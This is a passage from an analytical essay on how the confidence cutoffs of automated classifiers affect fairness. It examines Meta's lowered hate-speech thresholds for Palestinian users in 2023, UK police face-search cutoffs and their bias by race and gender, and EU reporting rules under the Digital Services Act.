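But appeals correct only the mistakes that writers contest. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 of 10,000 harmless SAE posts and 200 of 10,000 harmless AAE posts. SAE writers appeal 40% of the removals, AAE writers appeal 20%, and every appeal succeeds. The platform restores 40 posts in each dialect, so its appeal records look even, but 60 SAE posts and 160 AAE posts remain wrongly removed. If the platform promptly cancels the strikes for restored posts, the chance of suspension in the three-strike example falls to 2.3%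 for SAE writers and 21.6% for AAE writers, but the ratio between them rises from 4 to more than 9.

Users in the European Union can challenge moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Reversal rates vary widely between companies. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 that TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints and YouTube in 9.6%.

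TikTok's 46.2% reversal rate on appeals is compatible with its 97.6% accuracy. At that accuracy, 24,000 out of a million automated removals would be wrong. If all 24,000 of those users appealed, along with 28,000 whose posts did break the rules, TikTok would reverse 46% of the removals appealed. The reversal rate covers only users who appeal, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for everyone whose posts were removed.

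Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can establish a minimum number of wrongful removals. If a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and by the original standard, the removal was wrong by the platform's own rules, so each such reversal counts toward the minimum. In their invented example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken the promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were undeserved. The minimum holds no matter how few people appeal. It can't be used to compare dialects, though, because two groups can have the same minimum and very different numbers of uncorrected mistakes, as in the example of 40 reversals each.

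None of these published figures is broken down by race or dialect. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites earlier research in which Black and trans users were more likely to have harmless comments removed. But it remains unknown how often platforms wrongly suspend AAE writers compared with SAE writers, and small test sets can't provide a reliable estimate. Subasi and Chudziak found that false positive rates differed by 8 percentage points between two language groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. It rested on 2 mistakes out of 12 harmless videos in one group and 4 out of 46 in the other.

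Suspensions are also the moderation decisions outsiders have the least chance to check. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that rules on disputes between users and platforms in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that from April 2025 to March 2026, it overturned 52% of the content removals it could examine. It also received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. Over 5,000 were eligible, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases, and the centre overturned 35% of those suspensions.

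When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre rules for the user by default. These default rulings made up 72% of its decisions, and they probably explain much of why, in Maynard's data, platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes decided by such outside bodies. The rulings aren't binding, so a user who wins by default may still not get the account back.

Even when a platform cooperates, the centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension. Under a strike rule, that post may have broken the rules while the earlier strikes were mistakes. A reviewer who sees only that post would then uphold the suspension, so a fair review has to cover every strike that counted towards it.

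## Meta's cutoffs for Arabic-language content and its later reversal

Platforms rarely reveal which cutoffs they use or when they change them. Meta's cutoffs after the war began in October 2023 are partly known because journalists obtained the numbers from inside the company. Within two weeks, Meta had sharply lowered the confidence it required before hiding a comment, with the largest reduction for Palestinians. In January 2025, it announced that it would generally raise its cutoffs.

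### From 80% to 25%

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people, and Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed more than 18,000 by mid-December. Hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram, which Meta owns. Schechner and colleagues reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on 21 October 2023 (*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*) that Meta's managers had tightened the automatic filters across the region, and then again for the Palestinian territories alone.

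US Senator Elizabeth Warren set out the *Journal*'s figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its system was at least 80% certain it broke the rules. After the attack, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, one of the emergency measures it had also used in earlier wars and during the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Soon afterwards, it lowered the threshold to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

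Meta said the first change had not worked equally well everywhere. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, an Israeli summary of the *Journal*'s story, reports that the 40% cutoff produced good results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent content kept coming from Palestinian areas. A Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more of the comments from Palestinian areas broke the rules, so the company had to lower the cutoff further to match the results elsewhere.

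Staff objected in an internal forum for Muslim employees. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee wrote: "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment." The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* (2024) later described leaked messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

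The three percentages come from the *Journal*'s reporting, which Warren and Ynetnews repeat without independent evidence. But Meta explained the change to the *Journal* and confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments, which it called a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content". The separate Palestinian setting is therefore well established, and the exact numbers are slightly less so.

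### What the percentages imply

If the scores were calibrated, the cost formula turns each cutoff into a judgement about how bad it is to hide a harmless comment compared with leaving up a harmful one.

| Setting | Cutoff | False flag compared with a miss | Chance that a comment exactly at the cutoff is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 4 times as bad | 20% |
| Much of the Middle East | 40% | two thirds as bad | 60% |
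| Palestinian territories | 25% | one third as bad | 75% |

At a cutoff of 80%, a false flag counts four times as much as a miss, and at 25% it counts a third as much. The region-wide change cut the relative weight on false flags by a factor of six, and the further change for Palestinians halved it, for a twelvefold drop overall.

Under these settings, Meta would hide a comment that scored 30% if its author was in Gaza and leave it up if its author was in Israel. If the scores were calibrated, between 60% and 75% of comments scoring between 25% and 40% would be harmless. Lowering the cutoff from 40% to 25% for Palestinians would therefore have hidden more harmless comments than harmful ones. Anyone defending that choice would have to argue that missing a harmful comment was considerably worse than hiding a harmless one.

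All of this depends on whether a score of 25% meant a 25% chance of a violation, and there was already reason to doubt that for Palestinian Arabic.

### What Meta had learned about Palestinian Arabic

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into an armed conflict between Israel and Hamas. Users complained that Meta was removing Palestinian posts by mistake, and the Oversight Board called for an independent review. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in 2022.

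BSR concluded that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, so the training data would have contained less of it. As with AAE in the toxicity datasets, some of the people who labeled the data probably also lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge the posts. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect.

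This was an inference about causes. BSR listed the higher error rates as something for Meta to investigate and gave no false positive rate for any dialect. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, but nobody had data on how often users in each language broke the rules, so this finding can't be used to compare error rates.

In 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had recently lost Hebrew-speaking staff. BSR's interviews and documents indicated that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew, although it also removed some Israeli posts by mistake.

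In its reply, *Israel and Palestine Due Diligence Exercise*, Meta (2022) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and had begun experimenting with one that would identify the dialect of an Arabic post, to help send it to a suitable reviewer. That could improve human review, but it wouldn't correct a hate speech classifier's score for the post, and a comment that Meta hides automatically may never reach a reviewer. A year later, according to Schechner and colleagues, Meta's tools still performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic and in some cases had too little Hebrew data to work well.

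A poor classifier could also explain why the 40% cutoff seemed to fail in the Palestinian territories. If the model separates harmful from harmless comments badly in one dialect, it misses more abuse in that dialect at any given cutoff, even when people write no more of it. In the earlier invented example of low separability, an operator would have to lower the AAE cutoff from 1.5 to 1.0 to miss no more abuse in AAE than in SAE, and the false positive rate for AAE would double from 16% to 31%. Lowering the cutoff to compensate for a weak model therefore means wrongly flagging more harmless comments from speakers of the dialect it classifies worst.

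### The Oversight Board's decisions of December 2023

The Oversight Board reviewed two removals from the first weeks of the war and decided both in 12 days. *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerned a Facebook video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers on 7 October. Meta's automated systems had removed both videos, and Meta restored them behind warning screens after the Board selected the cases. The Board approved the restorations but objected that Meta still excluded the videos from its recommendations.

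Meta told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the confidence thresholds of its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board noted that this made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts and more likely to remove harmless ones. The Board's decisions don't give the thresholds or mention a separate setting for Palestinians. They concern removing posts, whereas the *Journal*'s figures were for hiding comments, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the same emergency measures.

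The Board partly agreed with Meta. It accepted that a crisis can require exceptional temporary measures and that a company may legitimately put safety first for a time, if the restrictions are proportionate. But it held that safety did not justify erring towards removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. It also criticised the lack of human oversight in the hospital case, where a classifier's score decided both the removal and the user's appeal.

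Neither case clearly shows that the lower cutoffs caused a mistake. Meta removed the hostage video because it matched a copy in a bank of banned videos. In the hospital case, the Board suggested only that the lower cutoff may have made matters worse. Meta had rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level", so the post might have been removed under the old cutoff too. The case is better evidence of poor calibration, since the classifiers assigned high confidence to a video that Meta later called borderline.

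Meta withheld the strikes that normally follow when it automatically removes a video for matching one in a bank, so mistaken removals didn't add up to suspensions. BSR had found that false strikes were a serious problem in 2021 and stayed on the accounts of users who didn't appeal. The Board welcomed the exemption but considered it insufficient, because removing a video still stops a journalist or witness from sharing it.

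As of 11 December 2023, more than nine weeks after the attack, Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds. PBS reported that Meta said it would take no further action on the Board's decisions because it had already restored the videos and the Board had made no recommendations. A year later, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but did not say when.

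### What the documented cases can show

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) is the largest published collection of complaints from this period. The organisation asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of suppressed posts expressing any view on Israel and Palestine. It examined 1,285 emailed reports, excluded those with too little evidence or context, and documented 1,050 cases in October and November 2023. In 1,049 of them, Meta had removed or restricted peaceful content supporting Palestine; the other case involved content supporting Israel. In more than 300 cases, users couldn't appeal.

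Human Rights Watch cautions that this distribution doesn't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. People chose whether to send in a report, and those who follow a human rights organisation may differ from other users. The 1,049 to 1 split therefore can't be used to estimate how unevenly Meta made mistakes. Calculating an error rate for each side would also require the number of harmless posts Meta left alone, which nobody knows.

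The cases are also a poor match for the change in cutoffs. Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, but Meta had lowered its cutoffs in only one region. Human Rights Watch attributes many of the removals to Meta's ban on praising or supporting organisations it considers dangerous, a rule that can catch harmless political speech at any cutoff. At least by Human Rights Watch's own reading of the posts, the collection does establish that wrongful restrictions were numerous and widespread.

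The BBC compared engagement with news organisations' Facebook pages in the year before the attack and the year after. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets, rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones, and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. Arabic alone evidently didn't cause the drop. But engagement depends on how Facebook ranks posts and on whether readers are online, and the war disrupted internet access in Gaza, so these figures can't isolate the effect of a comment filter on Instagram.

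### Does a crisis justify a lower cutoff?

The best argument for Meta is that a surge of abuse changes what a score means. Suppose the scores were calibrated before the war, and the distribution of scores stayed the same among harmful comments and among harmless ones. If the odds that a comment was harmful then rose fivefold, a comment scoring 44% would have had an 80% chance of breaking the rules. If the odds rose tenfold, a comment scoring 29% would have had that same chance. Meta could have lowered its cutoff to 40% for that reason without caring any less about false flags.

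Ynetnews reports an increase in violent content and a five- to tenfold rise in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. This argument depends on the share of comments that were harmful, which a rise in volume doesn't establish, but a large rise in that share during the first days is plausible. Meta was also likely to be short of reviewers, as it had been in May 2021, when its caseload reached ten times the usual level on peak days.

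A second argument is that incitement does more damage during a war, since a threat is more likely to end in violence. But mistaken removals also do more damage, because ordinary users were supplying much of the news when few outside journalists could enter Gaza. BSR had made a similar point about 2021. If the harm from each kind of error doubled, the right cutoff would stay the same.

These arguments could justify the region-wide cut for a short time, but they give much less support to the lower cutoff for Palestinians. To hold everyone to one standard, Meta would have needed evidence that a comment scoring 25% in the Palestinian territories was as likely to break the rules as one scoring 40% in Israel or Lebanon. The spokesperson claimed roughly this in saying that more Palestinian comments broke the rules. If that was accurate, a lower cutoff there might have been consistent with equal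 treatment.

It isn't clear that Meta could have known this. BSR had found that no data existed on the prevalence of violations in individual countries. If Meta relied on its classifiers to count violations, a model that wrongly flagged harmless Palestinian Arabic would have inflated the count. Having people who read the dialect label a sample of comments near each cutoff would have been a better check, but Meta hasn't published the results of any such check. In September 2024, in *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"*, the Oversight Board urged Meta to start tracking how much content attacks particular groups, a step BSR had recommended two years earlier.

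Meta set these cutoffs by place, so a Palestinian who wrote in English would also have faced the 25% cutoff. Language still mattered, because a cutoff has an effect only where a classifier produces usable scores. If the Hebrew classifier gave most Hebrew abuse low scores, lowering its cutoff to 40% would have caught little of it, and a rule that formally covered every language would have mainly affected Arabic speakers.

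BSR had cleared Meta of intentional bias in 2021, defining this as deliberately treating some people differently from others. The 25% cutoff seems to fit that definition, even if Meta's only motive was to reduce abuse. Raising the cutoff can compensate for a model that scores a dialect too harshly. On the public evidence, Meta instead lowered the cutoff for the people whose harmless comments it had most reason to think it was already misclassifying.

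### The move towards higher cutoffs in 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". It would also stop scanning for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta had already withdrawn its measures for the Israel-Gaza war, so this was a separate change in its general approach.

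Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) cites mistaken removals as a reason for the change. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly.

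Higher cutoffs were only one cause of the fall in mistakes. Meta had also switched off some error-prone systems, given others more information, and added layers of review. Mistakes can also fall because a company removes less content. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. With no change in precision, that 54% fall in removals would mean 54% fewer mistakes.

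Precision seems to have risen less than the number of mistakes fell. The estimate for December 2024 implies that between 80% and 90% of removals were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta may have measured the 2024 and 2026 figures differently.

Meta said that harmful content mostly stayed at similar levels, and that the main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta tracks the prevalence of harmful content, which is an estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule.

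| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection technology |
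| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The figure has roughly tripled, but changes in measurement make it impossible to say how much of the increase is real. The effort to reduce mistakes had some effect, since Meta attributed a further increase in the second quarter of 2025 to it and took additional steps to limit the increase. The fall at the end of 2025 suggests that Meta could catch more of this content by adjusting its detection.

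The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily, without saying publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in conflict. The Board was now concerned about missed abuse, which BSR had found to be the larger problem in Hebrew in 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated filters make many mistakes and hoped that Meta would loosen them uniformly, not only for contentious political topics in the United States.

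In 2026 Meta is replacing older classifiers with newer AI models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports early tests in which the new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Moving a cutoff can't reduce both false positives and missed violations, so if the result holds up in regular use, Meta has become better at separating harmful from harmless content.

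It is unknown whether Arabic speakers have benefited, because the reported cuts in mistakes are for the United States and the precision figures are worldwide averages. A small group can have very poor results with little effect on the average. For example, if Palestinian Arabic made up 1% of Facebook's removals, half of those removals were mistakes, and precision on everything else was 91.4%, overall precision would still be 91%.

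## The cutoff for police face searches in the United Kingdom

Meta has not published error rates by dialect, so nobody outside the company can work out how its changes of cutoff affected Palestinian users. British police face searches are better documented. The software compares faces instead of classifying language, but it also produces scores, and a cutoff determines which scores count as possible matches. The UK's national measurement laboratory has published error rates for several ethnic groups at five cutoffs. Journalists have also obtained police documents about a decision to raise the cutoff because of bias. Police chiefs reversed that decision a month later.

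### How the laboratory tested the software

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take when they detain someone. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a CCTV camera or a doorbell, can search for that face among them. Software from the company Cognitec scores how closely each stored face resembles the picture and lists the best candidates. It leaves out any face that scores below the cutoff, so a search can return no candidates. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test results published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

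The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on 401 actors, extras and teenage police cadets. The laboratory added their photos to about 180,000 custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photo it had left out.

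The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that wrongly return at least one candidate. It is like the FPR in earlier sections, but for searches instead of posts. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photo, which equals 1 minus the FNR.

With no cutoff, the software ranked the right photo first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Police still need a cutoff because many of the people they look for may not be in the database, and without a cutoff every search for one of those people would return a list of strangers.

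### False positives at five cutoffs

| Cutoff | False positive rate, Black subjects | False positive rate, White subjects | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | none |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 | none |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 | about 140 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 | 4.4 |

As the cutoff falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates shrinks from about 140 to 4.4, while the difference grows from 5.5 to 39.4 points. The ratio and difference also moved in opposite directions in the invented dialect example. At 0.70, more than half the searches for a Black person who isn't in the database return somebody else's face.

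The ratio of 140 is unreliable. The laboratory reports a standard error of 0.04 points for the White rate of 0.04%, which is what the formula gives when one person accounts for all of a group's false matches. With a second such person the ratio would have been closer to 70, and with none it would have been undefined. The difference of 5.5 points is much more reliable. If the groups had equal rates, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

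The figure for Black subjects also combines two very different rates. At a cutoff of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, compared with 0.1% for White women. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was 71.6%. Rates also varied by age. At 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

### The price of a higher cutoff

| Cutoff | False positive rate, all subjects | Hit rate, all subjects | Hit rate, Black subjects | Hit rate, White subjects |
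|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 removes every false positive in the test, but the software then misses 8.1% of the people it should find, up from 1.0%. The miss rate also differs by race, at 13.1% for Black subjects and 8.7% for White ones. A miss mainly harms victims of crime and anyone the offender goes on to hurt, and does little harm to the person in the picture.

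On these photos, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The hit rates for Black and White subjects are almost equal there, and the laboratory considered the remaining differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. But the false positive rate for Black women was still 1.2%, and a test with only 60 Black women could easily miss a real difference of that size.

The results seem to show both faults described earlier, score shift and low separability. Asian subjects had a higher false positive rate than White subjects at 0.80 (4.0%) but also a higher hit rate at 0.90 (97.9%), as if the software had raised all their scores. For Black subjects, non-matching faces scored too high and matching faces more often scored below 0.90. A separate, higher cutoff for Asian subjects could bring both of their error rates level with those of White subjects, but none of the five cutoffs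 would do that for Black subjects.

One cutoff also implies different trade-offs for different groups. Suppose police lower the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.80, and half of their searches are for people in the database. Per 1,000 searches, the test's rates imply:

| Searches for | Extra correct matches | Extra searches that return only wrong faces |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 8 | 12.5 |
| White subjects | 9 | 0.2 |
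| Black women | 7 | 43.5 |

If we count a false match as half as bad as a miss, this change is worth making overall, and it adds almost no false matches for White subjects. In searches for Black women, however, it does more harm than good by that standard, because each extra correct match comes with about six extra false matches.

### Who bears a false match

When the software wrongly matches a picture of an unknown suspect to a custody photo in the database, it harms the person in the custody photo, not the suspect. That person may come under suspicion for a crime they had nothing to do with. They usually, but not always, belong to the same demographic group as the suspect, so the false positive rates above are only an indirect measure of the risk to people in the database.

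To estimate that risk more closely, the laboratory recalculated its results as if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people they arrest. At a cutoff of 0.70, Black women were 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, though they make up about 1% of the arrests used. White men were 29% of those candidates and make up 69% of the arrests. If police searched equally often for each group, Black women would be 37% of the false candidates, so each group's share also depends heavily on whom police search for.

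These shares come from a test database with equal numbers of photos from each group, but the police database is unlikely to be so balanced. If its 19 million photos follow the arrest figures, it holds more than 400 times as many photos of White men as the test did, but only about six times as many of Black women. A larger pool contains more lookalikes, so the gap between the groups could be much narrower in practice than in the test, and might even reverse.

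The test's overall rates don't transfer to police use either. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test database. If every photo had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 2.7% in the test would become about 94% in police use. The real figure must be lower, since many police searches return no candidate. One likely reason is that police often search with poor pictures, which may score lower against every face, including the right one. The test subjects' photos were in focus and mostly well posed. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the cutoff to the quality of their images.

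### A month at a higher cutoff

Police chiefs knew about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office published the test results in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey used police documents to trace what happened in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*. The chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more incorrect matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher cutoff.

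With the higher cutoff, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be about 10,500 fewer searches returning a possible match. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced results "of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the change the next month. The NPCC recorded in its own documents that the higher cutoff had significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender, but had also significantly harmed operations.

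The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which cutoff was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* reports a hit rate of over 99% at the police's operational setting. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a cutoff of 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false positives is large, but not with 0.85.

The fall from 56% to 14% could mean two very different things. If the laboratory's hit rates held for police pictures, the forces mostly lost false leads. At a cutoff of 0.90, the software would still find about 93% of the people it found at 0.80, so the 14% of searches that still returned someone would include nearly all the correct matches. Of the 56 searches in every 100 that returned someone under the old cutoff, at least 41 would have produced only wrong faces.

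The other possibility is that blurred CCTV stills score so much lower than studio portraits that the higher cutoff also removed many correct matches, in which case the forces had a serious complaint. To find out, the NPCC needed to know how many of the lost candidates were the right person, which it couldn't learn by counting the searches that returned somebody. It could have had trained officers check a sample of the candidates that scored between the two cutoffs, separately for each ethnic group, and then considered a cutoff in between.

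Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the NPCC, defended the reversal in a statement quoted by the news site DESIblitz, saying the decision "was not taken lightly" and was made to protect the public. Police base much of their case on human checks. A trained operator looks at the candidates first, then an investigator, and police are supposed to treat any match as a lead that needs other evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

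Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told the journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time. Two police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, concluded in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

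The police were entitled to count missed offenders as a harm, and a cutoff that leaves a rapist unidentified isn't automatically fairer. But their evidence was weak. They justified returning to a setting they knew was biased by citing the number of leads it produced, when the objection to that setting was that too many of its leads were wrong.

### Who sets the cutoff, and who checks

In a written answer to Parliament on 25 March 2026, *Police*, Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that one chief constable sets the cutoff for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches (Jones, 2026). She said that the Home Office issues no guidance on the cutoff, and that the NPCC and forces consider the technology's effects under their legal duty to have regard to equality.

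The ministry bought the software and paid for the test that revealed its bias, but it let a chief constable choose the setting that determines how much the bias matters. This arrangement has some merit because police know more about investigations than ministers do. But the chief constable answers first to forces that want more leads, and people who might be wrongly matched have no comparable say in the decision.

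The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in the week before the results came out, some 14 months after the police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

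The regulator was already auditing police forces. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the regulator examined searches of stored images at Leicestershire Police, and that Essex Police had paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. By August 2026 the regulator had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, including checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

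The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine these searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a news post from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectors' November 2026 findings. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and police did not always record their searches. Both findings weaken the case for the lower cutoff, which depends on officers catching the software's mistakes. The lack of a record of why someone became a suspect also makes it hard to know how often a false match led to questioning, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is less reassuring.

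The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, up from 56% before the 2024 change. The increase could come from a lower cutoff, different pictures or a different way of counting, and outsiders can't tell which while the cutoff is secret.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is new software from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the same test with this software, which scores faces on a different scale from Cognitec's. The highest score for a wrong face was 3051 and the lowest for a right one was 3981, so the software made no mistakes at any cutoff from 3052 to 3981.

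This is a large improvement in the software itself, but outside that range of cutoffs, gaps between groups return.

| Cutoff | Measure | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | False positive rate | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 3500 | False positive rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3500 | Hit rate | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7727 | Hit rate | 90.2% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

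At a cutoff of 2010, the differences by ethnicity and gender were not statistically significant, but at 7727 the difference between Black women and Black men was. Jones accurately told Parliament that the new software "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the software "without bias", omitting the qualification about settings.

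The perfect range between 3051 and 3981 may also not hold in police use. The best lookalike among 19 million photos will probably score higher than the best among 180,000, and poor pictures will lower the scores of correct matches, so the range could disappear. The test was small too. It found no false matches for any of 60 Black women, but at the usual 95% confidence level that is still compatible with about one Black woman in 20 being falsely matched.

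A very accurate system can still have unequal error rates. CaraComp cites research in which the best system available in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Both rates may be tiny, so police would need to know each group's rate at the cutoff they use.

The new software is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests early in 2026, but in March Jones still said they would take place in the coming months. The ministry now says forces can begin using the software in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias in the old software.

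The government plans a law that would require independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), a new oversight body would monitor compliance and enforce standards. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a particular use of the technology was acceptable, and how national technical standards would emerge. Those standards would have to cover the cutoff, because Idemia's software could pass a bias test at 3500 and then produce unequal errors at 2010. A pass would mean little unless police had to use the tested setting or test again whenever they changed it.

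## Who must set, justify and disclose a cutoff

A toxicity classifier, like face-matching software, can pass a bias test at one cutoff and then be used at another. Rules about accuracy or discrimination do not prevent this unless they also cover the cutoff, and few such rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States do. The most specific rule that covers cutoffs dates from 1978 and concerns job tests.

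### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Those that use automated tools must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the tools. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) pointed out that "accuracy" is vague. Taken literally, it is also a poor measure when violations are rare.

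The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms since July 2025 to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system in standard templates. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break these figures down by official language.

The templates have no field for the cutoff. The closest is a text box, limited to 5,000 characters, for a "qualitative description of the parameters set" for the automated tools. A platform could probably fill it by writing that it requires high confidence before removing a post. The false positive rate appears only in a list of optional measures that a platform may discuss. Platforms should describe how error rates vary between demographic groups "where possible", but the templates don't mention dialect.

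Regulators can find out more than the public. Under Article 40 of the Act, the Commission can order a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, and that explanation would surely have to cover a cutoff. Outside auditors also examine these platforms every year. A user whose harmless post was removed must rely on the published reports.

### What a reader can learn from the reports

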